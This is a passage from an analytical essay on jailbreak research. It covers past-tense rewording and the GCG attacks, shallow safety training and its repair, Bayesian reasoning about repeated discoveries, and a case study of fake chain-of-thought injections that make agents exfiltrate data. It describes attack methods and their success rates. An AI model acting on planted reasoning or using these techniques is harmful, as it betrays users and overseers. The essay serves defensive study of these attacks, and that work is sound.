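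**A model trained by a different method** can show whether the weakness comes from the training method. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on conversations in which Llama 2 7B chat supplied the answers. Across five sets of harmful requests, the new model gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time, almost as rarely as its teacher, the chat model. But the GCG attack broke the new model within the first few steps, while the teacher was much slower and harder to break. The two models have the same base and refuse plain requests about equally often, so the difference must come from how they learned to refuse. Meade and colleagues attribute it to preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between good and bad replies. Another possible explanation is that the teacher had far more safety training.

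A model can look immune because the attack didn't suit it. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, and separately as questions about the future. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded, with 20 rewordings of each.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
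|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

The 20 attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense rewording worked on GPT-4o for 57% of requests. Someone who tried only the future tense would have concluded that Claude could handle changes of tense. Before citing a model as lacking a weakness, it is worth trying several versions of the attack on it, and the same number on every other model.

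R2D2 was the most vulnerable of the five, although its developers had trained it specifically against GCG. It also answered 23% of direct requests, so it was already weak without an attack.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini probably had the same kind of safety training, because rewording harmful requests in the past tense worked on 88% of requests to GPT-4o and 83% to GPT-4o mini. That may well be true, but similar success rates are poor evidence for it, since the rate for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini was 82%.

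A more direct approach is to train related models for comparison. An experimenter could train each of two unrelated base models on each of two safety datasets, producing four models. If role-play worked on about 60% of requests for both models trained on one dataset and 10% for both trained on the other, the weakness would come from the safety data. If the success rate depended on the base model instead, the weakness would come from pretraining. If role-play worked equally well on all four, the cause could be anything they had in common, including web text and the training method.

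### What retraining can show

Retraining the target can have three quite different results. It may stop the known prompts while new prompts with the same pattern still work. It may stop the whole pattern while other attacks blamed on the same cause still work. Or it may stop those other attacks too, without having included any examples of them, and only this last result is much evidence about the cause. (A later section covers retraining results for GPT-5.6.)

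Andriushchenko and Flammarion seem to give an example of the first. GCG suffixes made on Vicuna worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 but only 1% on GPT-4o. Rewriting requests in the past tense worked for 65% on GPT-4o, according to the same judge. They take this as a sign that developers can patch known attacks while their models remain vulnerable to new ones. But Meade and colleagues found that suffixes often fail on models they weren't made on, even when nobody has patched those models. A new GCG search on GPT-4o would better test whether anything had been repaired, although it would require access to the weights.

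In their own experiment, retraining repaired GPT-3.5's vulnerability to one pattern, harmful requests written in the past tense. They fine-tuned the model on refusals of 394 such prompts, made from 50 requests, and mixed in ordinary conversations in different proportions. They then tested it on 50 other requests.

| Refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
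|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair also worked on new requests, so the model had learned more than a list of forbidden questions. But the versions that blocked nearly every attack also refused many more harmless requests. Further tests could check how these versions handle harmless questions about history and whether they now refuse harmful requests in the future tense. If they do refuse future-tense requests, the training repaired more than the model's handling of the past tense.

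Qi and colleagues came closer to testing a cause. They argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Llama 2 7B chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases. When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin with a refusal phrase, the share of its replies that were harmful fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Training a model to produce such an opening is therefore an easy way to make it look safe. They then gave the base and chat models the same harmful answers and compared their next-token probabilities, which differed a great deal at the start of the answers and much less further on.

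On this account, several attacks should all work because little in the model prevents it from complying once its reply has started without a refusal. An attacker can write the opening of the reply, use GCG to make an agreeing opening likely, or keep sampling with unusual settings until the model happens not to open with a refusal.

To test this, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. Half the time the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and half the time it came at the start. The training also included harmless instructions paired with the model's original answers. On the 330 harmful instructions, the success rate of writing the first 40 tokens of the reply fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The rate for GCG fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and the rate for unusual sampling settings fell from 54.9%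 to 11.3%. The model's general quality dropped only slightly.

The result for written openings is the least surprising, because the training examples had that form. The other two results are better evidence for a shared cause, since the training contained no GCG suffixes or unusual settings. But half of the GCG attacks still worked, so shallow training is probably only part of the explanation for GCG. Comparison with a copy trained on 256 additional ordinary refusals would show how much of the improvement came from the depth of the examples rather than from extra safety training of any kind.

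Follow-up work suggests that the repair has limits. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer openings. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma 2 9B refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time, while a version with the deeper training refused 47 to 61% of the time, depending on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training merely moves the point of failure further into the reply. That seems a little harsh if the training examples stopped at 100 tokens, as they did for Qi and colleagues, because the training then partly carried over to openings five times as long.

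Zhang and colleagues also found that the models still represented the harm partway through a harmful reply. When they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of such a reply, the activations there distinguished it from harmless replies almost perfectly. Stopping replies that this check identified as harmful cut the success rates of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR from more than half to under 3%. This is some evidence against the idea that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, at least once the reply is under way. At the start of the reply, however, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart, so such a flaw could still play a role there.

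Other training methods spread the effect of safety training further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that introducing the training in stages suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 nearly three times as strongly as standard training did, averaged over three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the conversation before committing to a decision. Most of the effect of its safety training falls in the assessment and around the decision. Overwriting the decision still changed how safe the reply was, so the decision might be a new target for an attacker who could control it.

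For role-play, an experimenter could train a model to refuse harmful requests in spy stories and then run new searches for attacks. If the searches found attacks that used stories about doctors, the training would have repaired only some examples of the role-play pattern. If they found no attacks that used fiction, but did find some that phrased requests in the past tense, the training would have repaired the whole pattern. Both weaknesses could still have a common cause in the training process, because mismatched generalisation predicts many separate gaps, and closing one may not close the others.

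## Calculating how much partly independent discoveries prove

After these checks, two searches that both found role-play may turn out to be partly independent. Philosophers of science have ways to calculate how much their agreement should change a person's mind, but they disagree about when varied evidence is stronger.

### Why agreement counts at all

In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin argued for the existence of atoms by pointing out that thirteen different methods gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who thought this agreement "would be miraculous" if matter were not made of atoms and molecules.

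In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. If each method has a probability p of misleading us, the chance that m independent methods all do so is p^m. For p = 0.2, this is 4% with two methods and 0.8% with three.

Wimsatt also describes a case where this reasoning failed. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which some groups of organisms outlast or outbreed others. Nearly all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter in nature. If each model independently had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all twelve were wrong would be about four in a billion. But when Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, group selection had strong effects. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions common in the models, each of which made group selection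 look weaker. Every model included at least three. The modellers included supporters and sceptics of group selection, and Wimsatt thinks they made the same mistakes because they shared a habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

### Common causes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956 that if two events occur together more often than chance predicts, and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of two actors who tour together and eat at the same restaurants. The food is bad 10% of the time. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Reichenbach said that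 the food "screens off" one illness from the other, because once we know whether the food was bad, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is.

On a night when both actors are ill, the chance that the food was bad is 88%, so the two illnesses could still be a coincidence. We can use Reichenbach's principle to explain a pattern over many nights, but not to determine what happened on one of them. Two searches that find role-play on one target are like a single night, so their agreement could also be a coincidence.

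To get repeated trials, we could run both searches on twenty targets. If each search found that role-play attacks worked on ten targets, and the results were unrelated, about five targets would be on both lists. If nine or ten were on both, the cause would probably be something about those targets, since the searchers' habits were the same on all twenty. If both searches found that role-play worked on every target, the test could not distinguish a weakness in the targets from a habit of the searchers, because there would be no variation to compare.

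### Independence given the claim

Let H be the claim that role-play is a widespread weakness, and let A and B be the events that the first and second search find it. If H is true, both finds become more likely, so A and B are correlated even if the searches have nothing to do with each other. What we need is independence once we fix whether H is true:

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H)

P(A and B | not H) = P(A | not H) × P(B | not H)

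The bar means "given". Suppose a search finds role-play with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false, and we start 20% confident in H. The chance that the second search finds role-play is then 32% before we have any results, and 50% once the first search has found it. The searches can therefore be correlated even if they satisfy both equations.

### From two finds to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the new odds on H:

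odds after = odds before × P(evidence | H) ÷ P(evidence | not H)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One find has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and two independent finds have a ratio of 0.64 ÷ 0.04 = 16. Multiplying the starting odds by 16 raises a confidence of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 80% (odds of 4 to 1).

Now suppose there is a probability c that the second search simply copied its pattern from the first. If it did, both finds are exactly as probable as the first one alone, so the ratio becomes

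(0.8c + 0.64(1 − c)) ÷ (0.2c + 0.04(1 − c))

| Chance that the second search copied | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in H, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 80% |
| 10% | 11.7 | 75% |
| 50% | 6 | 60% |
| 100% | 4 | 50% |

Even a 10% chance of copying reduces the ratio by more than a quarter, because copying makes two searches much more likely to agree on a pattern that isn't a widespread weakness than they would be by coincidence. Auditing the searches' sources is therefore worth the effort even when copying seems unlikely.

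The bottom row slightly understates the evidence for H if the second search attacked a different target, because a copied prompt still has to work there. If the prompt would work 90% of the time when H is true and 45% of the time when H is false, the ratio would be 8 instead of 4.

### When searches share a habit

The result also depends heavily on how often searches find role-play when H is false. If shared habits raise that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, each find has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. Two finds then leave us 31% confident in H, and we would need about ten to match two finds in the original example.

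A shared habit can also weaken the evidence when the average stays at 0.2. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that good scientific evidence is often not independent if the claim it supports is false. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Physicists later explained this by the movement of the water's molecules. But if the cause had been a vital force in living things, seeing one kind of pollen jiggle would have made it much more likely that the next kind would too. Observations of two kinds of pollen are therefore not independent if the molecular explanation is false.

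For jailbreaks, suppose there are three possibilities:

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance that each search finds role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread weakness (H) | 20% | 80% |
| Habit shared by the attackers | 20% | 80% |
| Neither | 60% | 0% |

If H is false, a search still finds role-play 20% of the time on average, as in the original calculation. But all of those finds come from the shared habit, so the chance that both searches find role-play when H is false is 16%, not 4%. The likelihood ratio for two finds is then 0.64 ÷ 0.16 = 4, the same as for one, so the second find adds no evidence for H even though neither search copied the other. A hundred more finds by attackers with the same habit would add none either, since H and the habit would remain equally probable.

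### Searches that failed

The two successful searches may be the only successes out of ten. If the other eight ran in full and never found role-play, their failures are evidence too. A search fails with probability 0.2 if H is true and 0.8 if it is false, so each failure divides the odds by four. The ratio for all ten results is

16 × (1/4)^8 ≈ 0.00024

Our confidence in H falls from 80% to about 0.006%. The drop is so large because we would expect about eight successes in ten if H were true and two if it were false, and we got two.

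Real failures will usually count for less. If all eight searches used one attacker model that never writes fiction, their failures are closer to a single failure, which would reduce the ratio to 4. Failures also count for less when a search is unlikely to succeed whether or not H is true. If each of the eight searches had a 30% chance of finding role-play when H is true and a 10% chance when it is false, their failures would reduce the ratio from 16 to about 2.1, leaving us 35% confident in H.

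In practice, we may know only that ten teams were looking and that at least two found role-play. That would almost always happen if H were true and would happen 62% of the time if H were false, so the ratio is 1.6 and our confidence in H rises from 20% to 29%.

### Whether varied evidence is always stronger

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) showed that positive results from two instruments don't always prove more than two positive results from one. In its model, we don't know whether an instrument is perfectly accurate or a randomiser, which gives a positive result with some fixed probability whatever the truth is.

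A simplified version comes from Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. Let each instrument have a 20% chance of being accurate, and let a randomiser give a positive result 20% of the time. One positive result then has probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 if the claim is true and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it is false. The likelihood ratios for two positive results are:

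- from two separate instruments, (0.36 ÷ 0.16)² ≈ 5.1
- from one instrument used twice, (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2²) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2²) ≈ 7.3

The single instrument does better when we start with little trust in the instruments and randomisers seldom give positive results. A randomiser would then rarely give two positive results in a row, so the repetition makes us trust the instrument more. The advantage can be small. In an example where Bovens and Hartmann began with 50% confidence in the hypothesis, two positive results raised it to 80% when they came from one instrument and 77% when they came from two.

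Claveau objected that unreliable methods in science are more often biased than random. An economist who calculates a misleading correlation twice from the same data will get the same result both times. Repeating a test that is unreliable in this way adds no evidence. With the numbers above, repeating the test with one instrument leaves the ratio at 0.36 ÷ 0.16, or about 2.3, while using two separate instruments still gives 5.1.

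Claveau then considered partly independent instruments and found that more independence sometimes gave weaker support, even when the unreliability was systematic. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that the counterexamples disappear with a better one. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) considers less extreme instruments, which may be reliable but subject to random error, or biased without giving the same result every time.

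Jailbreak searches can suffer from both random error and bias. A target that samples its replies at random may answer a harmful request once and refuse it the next ten times, so repeating the attack reduces the random error. But a genetic algorithm that starts from DAN, a role-play prompt, will tend to return role-play prompts however often we run it.

Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive result can lower our confidence in a hypothesis when the same instrument tests a different prediction. For example, suppose someone claims that a model's safety training neglected fiction, and tests this with two new story prompts. Each prompt has a 30% chance of working if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The same judge assesses both replies, and it is equally likely to be fully accurate or to pass 90% of replies regardless of their content. If the judge passes the first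 prompt, the likelihood ratio for the claim is 1.2. If it passes the second as well, the ratio for both results together falls to 1.1, because two passes for prompts that were unlikely to work suggest that the judge will pass almost anything.

### Choosing the next search

Schupbach proposes a different test of whether a new method adds useful variety. The method should be able to rule out a specific rival explanation that the earlier methods did not. This requires that the new method be very likely to get the same result if the favoured explanation is true, and very unlikely to if the rival is true.

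Brown's experiments meet this standard although they were nearly identical, differing only in what was floating in the water. After the first pollen, he tried pollen from other plants, which ruled out the idea that only one species' pollen moved. He then tried powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force as the cause.

In the simplest case, the new result rules out one rival explanation, and all the remaining explanations predict the result equally well. The rival's probability is then divided among them in proportion to their earlier probabilities. Suppose H has a probability of 50%, a shared habit 40% and a biased judge 10%. Ruling out the habit would raise H to 50 ÷ 60, or 83%, while ruling out the judge would raise it to only 56%. It therefore usually makes sense to test the most probable rival first, unless another is much easier to test.

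For a more realistic choice, suppose that H and a shared habit are equally probable after two finds, as in the three-way example. The suspected habit is role-play that the attacker models learned from published jailbreaks. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next search | Finds role-play if H is true | Finds it if the habit explains the first two finds | Confidence in H if it does | Confidence in H if it doesn't |
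|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another attacker from the same base model | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Gradient search that writes readable text using Vicuna | 50% | 30% | 63% | 42% |
| The same attacker, told to avoid familiar jailbreaks | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| An attacker whose training data ends before ChatGPT's release | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

We learn nothing about which explanation is right from the search most likely to find role-play again. The gradient search looks the most different from the earlier ones, but it is less useful than the two below it because Vicuna's tuning data may also contain jailbreaks. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* makes the general point that methods can differ in their materials or theory without being independent in the sense that matters for probability. The third search changes only one instruction, but it better distinguishes the two explanations.

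Bovens and Hartmann's result supports repeating an experiment when the main worry is random error. Running the same prompt again takes little effort and helps show whether the first success was just a lucky sample. If the worry is a bias that would return every time, the next search should change whatever might be causing it. For example, someone who suspects the judge is biased could keep the same attacker and target but have human experts mark the replies.

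### What the calculation leaves out

The probabilities in these calculations are judgements, and any error in them compounds when we multiply the evidence from two finds. If we replace 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.7 and 0.3, two independent finds raise our confidence from 20% to 58%. With 0.9 and 0.1, they raise it to 95%. The control runs described earlier can help estimate how often a search finds role-play when H is false. Anyone who reports a final percentage should also give the starting confidence and the likelihood ratio, so that readers can substitute their own numbers.

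The philosopher Léna Soler doubts that any general procedure could replace judgement here. Scientists would first have to decide how different two methods must be to count as separate, which requires identifying every background assumption behind each. They also disagree about which kinds of evidence deserve the most weight. She seems right, but writing down the numbers can still show where two people disagree. One may think the second search probably copied the first, while the other thinks role-play is rare unless a target is weak to it.

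The calculation also updates only our confidence in H, the claim that role-play is a widespread weakness. Being 80% confident in H doesn't mean being 80% confident that the weakness is hard to fix. Wimsatt does link robustness to being fundamental, suggesting that the more fundamental laws of physics are those that can be derived in more independent ways. His suggestion is about how laws fit together in a theory, so it doesn't carry over to a flaw that many people can find because it is easy to find.

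Repeated finds also cannot settle the cause if the competing explanations predict them equally well. For example, searches might find role-play 80% of the time whether it exploits competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is then 1, however many searches find role-play. To tell the explanations apart, we need a result that they predict differently, such as the outcome of the retraining test described earlier.

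## A full case: text that imitates a model's own reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to act on its conclusions. An attacker can exploit this by writing a passage that sounds like the model's reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is allowed. Such a passage is called a jailbreak if it appears in a user's message and a prompt injection if it appears in a web page or tool result.

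Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) described the attack in March in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. In July, Wallace and colleagues reported the same attack in OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red, its trained attacker model. They write in a footnote that the attack was "independently novel" when discovered, and they name the March paper as concurrent work.

### What each paper claims

The developer's software labels each part of a model's input with a marker for its role: system instructions, user message, tool result, the model's reasoning or its reply. Ye and colleagues argue that models mostly infer a passage's role from how it sounds, even when that conflicts with the marker. They call this role confusion.

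This is a claim about a cause, and it covers any attack that imitates a trusted source. GPT-Red's discovery directly supports only the narrower claim that fake reasoning in a tool result can make certain OpenAI models carry out an attacker's command.

The two attacks have more in common than two prompts that share only the use of role-play. In the main example from Wallace and colleagues, a search result contains realistic content, fake reasoning that cites an invented policy, and a command to send private data to an outsider. The fake reasoning in Ye and colleagues' attack also includes invented policies. But this similarity could come from the models being attacked, because OpenAI's models often mention policy when they reason. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, of the University of Chicago's XLab, found the word "policy" in about 75% of gpt-oss-20b's refusals in one of their tests.

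GPT-Red explicitly labelled a passage as the assistant's thinking in at least three of the eight randomly chosen attacks that Wallace and colleagues print, whereas Ye and colleagues' attack relies on style alone.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) has a similar name but describes a different attack, which pads a harmful request with long, harmless reasoning. The padding draws the model's attention away from the harmful words and weakens its internal refusal signal. It doesn't need to make the model treat the request as already approved, so the paper should not count as another discovery of the same pattern.

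### Earlier versions

The attack was public well before March 2026. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, later updated), a survey, describes work that Kuo and colleagues published in February 2025. They altered the reasoning that models had displayed and put it back into requests that looked educational. Refusals fell from 98% to under 2% on models including OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

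The underlying weakness was partly known even earlier. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) found in *Breaking ReAct Agents* that once an agent's written thought includes a tool, the agent becomes much more likely to use it.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and ran a Kaggle contest to find its flaws. The model was a good target for attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, because OpenAI had built the gpt-oss models to show their full chain of thought. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes the prize-winning entry by Ye and Cui. The entry already included a classifier of the model's activations, which classified the fake reasoning the same way as the model's own. The fake-reasoning attack also worked on o4-mini.

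Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) entered part of the work from *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-Based Safety Guardrails* in the same contest. Their prompts copy the role markers to make the user's message seem to end early, then add a mock deliberation that approves the request. The best versions succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gpt-oss models. If the software does not filter out the copied markers, they would fool even a model that relied entirely on markers and ignored style. The result is therefore weaker evidence for role confusion than it looks.

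Chen and colleagues also used gradients to find suffixes that make a model skip straight to its final answer. Those suffixes don't have to imitate reasoning, so gradient search did not rediscover the pattern here.

Roe and colleagues repeated an approving passage up to 1,500 times, again with special markers around it. The attack worked best at about 1,000 repetitions, and the success rate reached about 85% when they could retry with different wordings of each request.

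| Date | Found by | Known links |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kuo and colleagues | None identified here |
| August 2025 | Ye and Cui | Their 2026 paper cites Kuo and colleagues |
| August 2025 | Chen and colleagues | Same contest; cite Kuo and colleagues |
| 2025 | Roe and colleagues | A tweet prompted the work; cite Kuo and colleagues |
| By July 2026 | GPT-Red | OpenAI ran the contest |

Ye and colleagues say they developed their attack in late 2025. But MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) announced on 27 August that Chen had placed in the same contest, so the entry probably dates from that month.

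The five reports probably have no more than three separate origins: Kuo and colleagues, Ye and Cui, and GPT-Red. There may be fewer, since Ye and Cui could have read the February paper before the contest. We can't tell from a later citation whether they did.

### How GPT-Red could have inherited the idea

Wallace and colleagues give no date for GPT-Red's discovery. They say they had trained earlier versions of the attacker over the previous six months and used them in training every production model since GPT-5.2. If the discovery happened in that period, it came after the contest, though perhaps before the March paper. In that case, "concurrent" fairly describes the two papers but not the two discoveries.

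The idea could have reached GPT-Red in several ways.

| Possible route | Reason to suspect it | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI trained after the contest | A search of that text for the contest entries and the 2025 papers |
| OpenAI's staff | OpenAI ran the contest | All examples and instructions that staff gave the attackers |
| Earlier attackers | OpenAI trained its models on their attacks | The date when fake reasoning first appeared in any attacker's logs |
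| A familiar style | GPT-5.5 reasons before it answers, probably in a style like its targets' | Attacks that GPT-5.5 writes before any attacker training |

According to a summary of the rules in *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, each competing team had to publish a Kaggle write-up explaining its strategy and discovery process, and upload its findings as datasets. GPT-5.5's training text might include some of these, as well as the papers by Kuo and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues don't report checking for this, and nothing in their paper shows that GPT-Red copied the attack from a write-up.

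GPT-Red could also have learned the attack through earlier attackers, without any outside text. If a predecessor of GPT-Red found the fake-reasoning attack, OpenAI could have trained GPT-5.5 on examples of it before turning that model into GPT-Red. In that case, the predecessor made the discovery, and GPT-Red started with some experience of defending against the attack.

"Independently novel" could mean only that the researchers had not seen the attack elsewhere. That may well be true, but a model's training data can include text that its developers have not read.

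### Why the attack appeared late in training

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which attacker and target train against each other. In each round, the program chooses a task for the target, such as searching the web, and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one of the search results. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the target delete a folder. The program then inserts GPT-Red's attack there, and the target continues its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.

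In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of targets with different weaknesses.

At first GPT-Red mostly wrote blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, and later it wrote fake reasoning. Wallace and colleagues saw the same sequence in smaller experiments, where the attacker started from a different internal model and the target was a smaller GPT-5 model.

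Fake reasoning appeared late, which is some evidence that the targets influenced the search. If GPT-Red had strongly favoured it from the beginning, we would expect to see it early. But an attacker that knew a list of published attacks might also start with the most famous prompt injection, which is probably the order to ignore earlier instructions, and move down the list as the targets learned to resist.

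Two control runs would help separate these explanations. One would use targets that don't learn, to see whether fake reasoning still appears late. The other would start from an attacker whose training data ends before February 2025, to rule out the 2025 publications as a source.

Some overlap with published work was likely anyway. Kaggle received more than 600 entries, and each team could report up to five problems. Suppose the contestants published ten distinct patterns and GPT-Red found ten, all drawn at random from a hundred equally likely ones. The chance of at least one match would be 67%. The agreement on fake reasoning is more interesting because fake reasoning was among the strongest attacks on both sides. If each side's top attack were drawn at random from the hundred, the two would match only 1% of the time. But an attack's strength depends on its target, and both sides attacked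 OpenAI's reasoning models.

### Why fake reasoning works

Ye and colleagues tested 313 harmful requests on six models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. For each request, another language model used examples of the target's reasoning to write an imitation that approved the request. The attack's success rate averaged about 60%, compared with 0 to 4% for the plain requests. The rate exceeded 80% on o4-mini and the gpt-oss models, and ranged from 17 to 52% on the GPT-5 models.

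Fake reasoning also worked in a prompt injection. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding fake reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

The researchers tried fake reasoning that approved requests for absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt or the user having a lucky coin. These justifications worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. The quality of the argument therefore hardly matters, which suggests that the fake reasoning doesn't work by persuasion. This result alone doesn't show that the model takes the passage for its own thinking.

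The researchers then had a language model reword each passage in normal English while keeping its argument. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing one characteristic phrase ("The user") reduced the rate from 61% to 42%, and tidying the fragmentary grammar reduced it to 26%. This is strong evidence that style matters, but it does not establish why, because rewording changes many things at once.

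Ye and colleagues used role probes to measure which role a model perceives. They put the same passages of ordinary web text inside each role's markers, then trained linear probes to identify the surrounding markers from the model's activations. Because the words were the same for every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. This hardly changed when they removed every marker (83%) or labelled the whole conversation as the user's (85%). So reasoning-like style has much the same effect inside the model as the reasoning marker, and a conflicting marker barely reduces that effect.

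The probes also predicted whether attacks would work. On gpt-oss-20b, the attacks that the probe scored as least like reasoning succeeded 9% of the time, and those it scored as most like reasoning succeeded 90%. But this comparison combined the original attacks with the reworded ones, so the probe may only have distinguished the two styles.

Owain Mogford, a professional security tester, repeated the work on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card and reproduced the main effects. But when he looked only at attacks in a single style, the probe no longer predicted which would succeed. He also found that about 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded passages lay outside the directions that the role probes measured.

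Mogford tried to settle the question by changing the activations directly. Pushing them along the probe's direction had little effect on success. Pushing them along a direction chosen specifically to change compliance also had little effect, so the method was probably too weak to show anything. Replacing the activations for the fake reasoning with those for the reworded version cut success from 75% to 25% on 16 requests, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much.

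One of the paper's authors replied that the probes measure an effect of the model's perception of roles, so pushing along their directions need not change its behaviour. The author based the causal claim mainly on another experiment, which kept the command in a web page fixed and changed only the text around it. The researchers wrote 212 versions of that text, many of which declared that the command came from a user, a tool or an assistant. Across 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% when the probe scored the command as least user-like to 70% when it scored the command as most user-like. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for the declared role.

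That is better evidence, because the command never changes. The inference still depends on the surrounding text affecting obedience only through the perceived role. A format that looks like a user's turn might also make the command look more urgent or relevant to the task. The author thinks any realistic factor of this kind would be part of how the model perceives a role, but that is debatable. The experiment also tests fake user commands, and the author accepts that the case for fake reasoning is harder to prove.

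No one has reported using role probes on GPT-Red's attacks. In the main example from Wallace and colleagues, the target refers to the planted passage as its own earlier reasoning, which fits role confusion. Researchers could fairly easily compare the human-designed attacks directly with GPT-Red attacks that also work on gpt-oss-20b. They could remove the label that marks a passage as the assistant's thinking, then separately remove the style, and see which change stops each attack. If GPT-Red's attacks depend mostly on the label and the human-designed ones mostly on style, the two exploit different cues, even if both cues lead the model to mistake the passage's source.

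### Which models share the weakness

All six models in the main attack experiments came from OpenAI. The researchers probed gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Only the two gpt-oss models were in both groups, and the experiments that linked probe scores to successful attacks used only gpt-oss-20b.

Both parts of the evidence extend to other developers' models, but in separate tests. On all four probed models, text in a user's style scored 76 to 88% as user text, even inside tool markers. In another test, the fake-reasoning attack worked 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on Minimax-M2. Chen and colleagues also report that their attacks worked on models from Alibaba, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

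This makes the attack widespread among the reasoning models of 2025, but their developers may not have created the weakness separately. Ye and colleagues noticed that several model families reasoned in a similar style, so one set of examples was enough to imitate most of them. Those models may have learned from each other's outputs or from similar text. A model that learned to reason in a very different style would be a useful comparison. If role confusion explains the attack, that model should resist imitations of OpenAI's style but be vulnerable to imitations of its own.

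GPT-Red adds little on this point because the training targets Wallace and colleagues name are all OpenAI models. Its discovery shows that the weakness persisted in one developer's newer models.

### What the repair changed

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's training. On a test set of fake-reasoning attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had learned to rank instructions by source but had not trained on attacks from self-play. The two models are several versions apart, so other changes may account for part of the improvement.

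The test attacks all came from one run of an attacker that specialised in fake reasoning, so a high score could mean that GPT-5.6 had learned to recognise patterns specific to that attacker. Other tests were further from the training data, because OpenAI held out whole classes of attack and types of task, including coding by agents. GPT-5.6's resistance on the held-out tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of these tests used only the strongest attacks, and scoring errors kept any model from reaching 100%, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that GPT-5.6 failed to generalise.

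Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways to resist a prompt injection. A model can perceive that the text came from a tool and so has no authority, or it can recognise a familiar kind of attack. They argue that existing defences mostly depend on recognising familiar attacks, which would explain why models do well on standard tests but fail against attackers who keep adapting.

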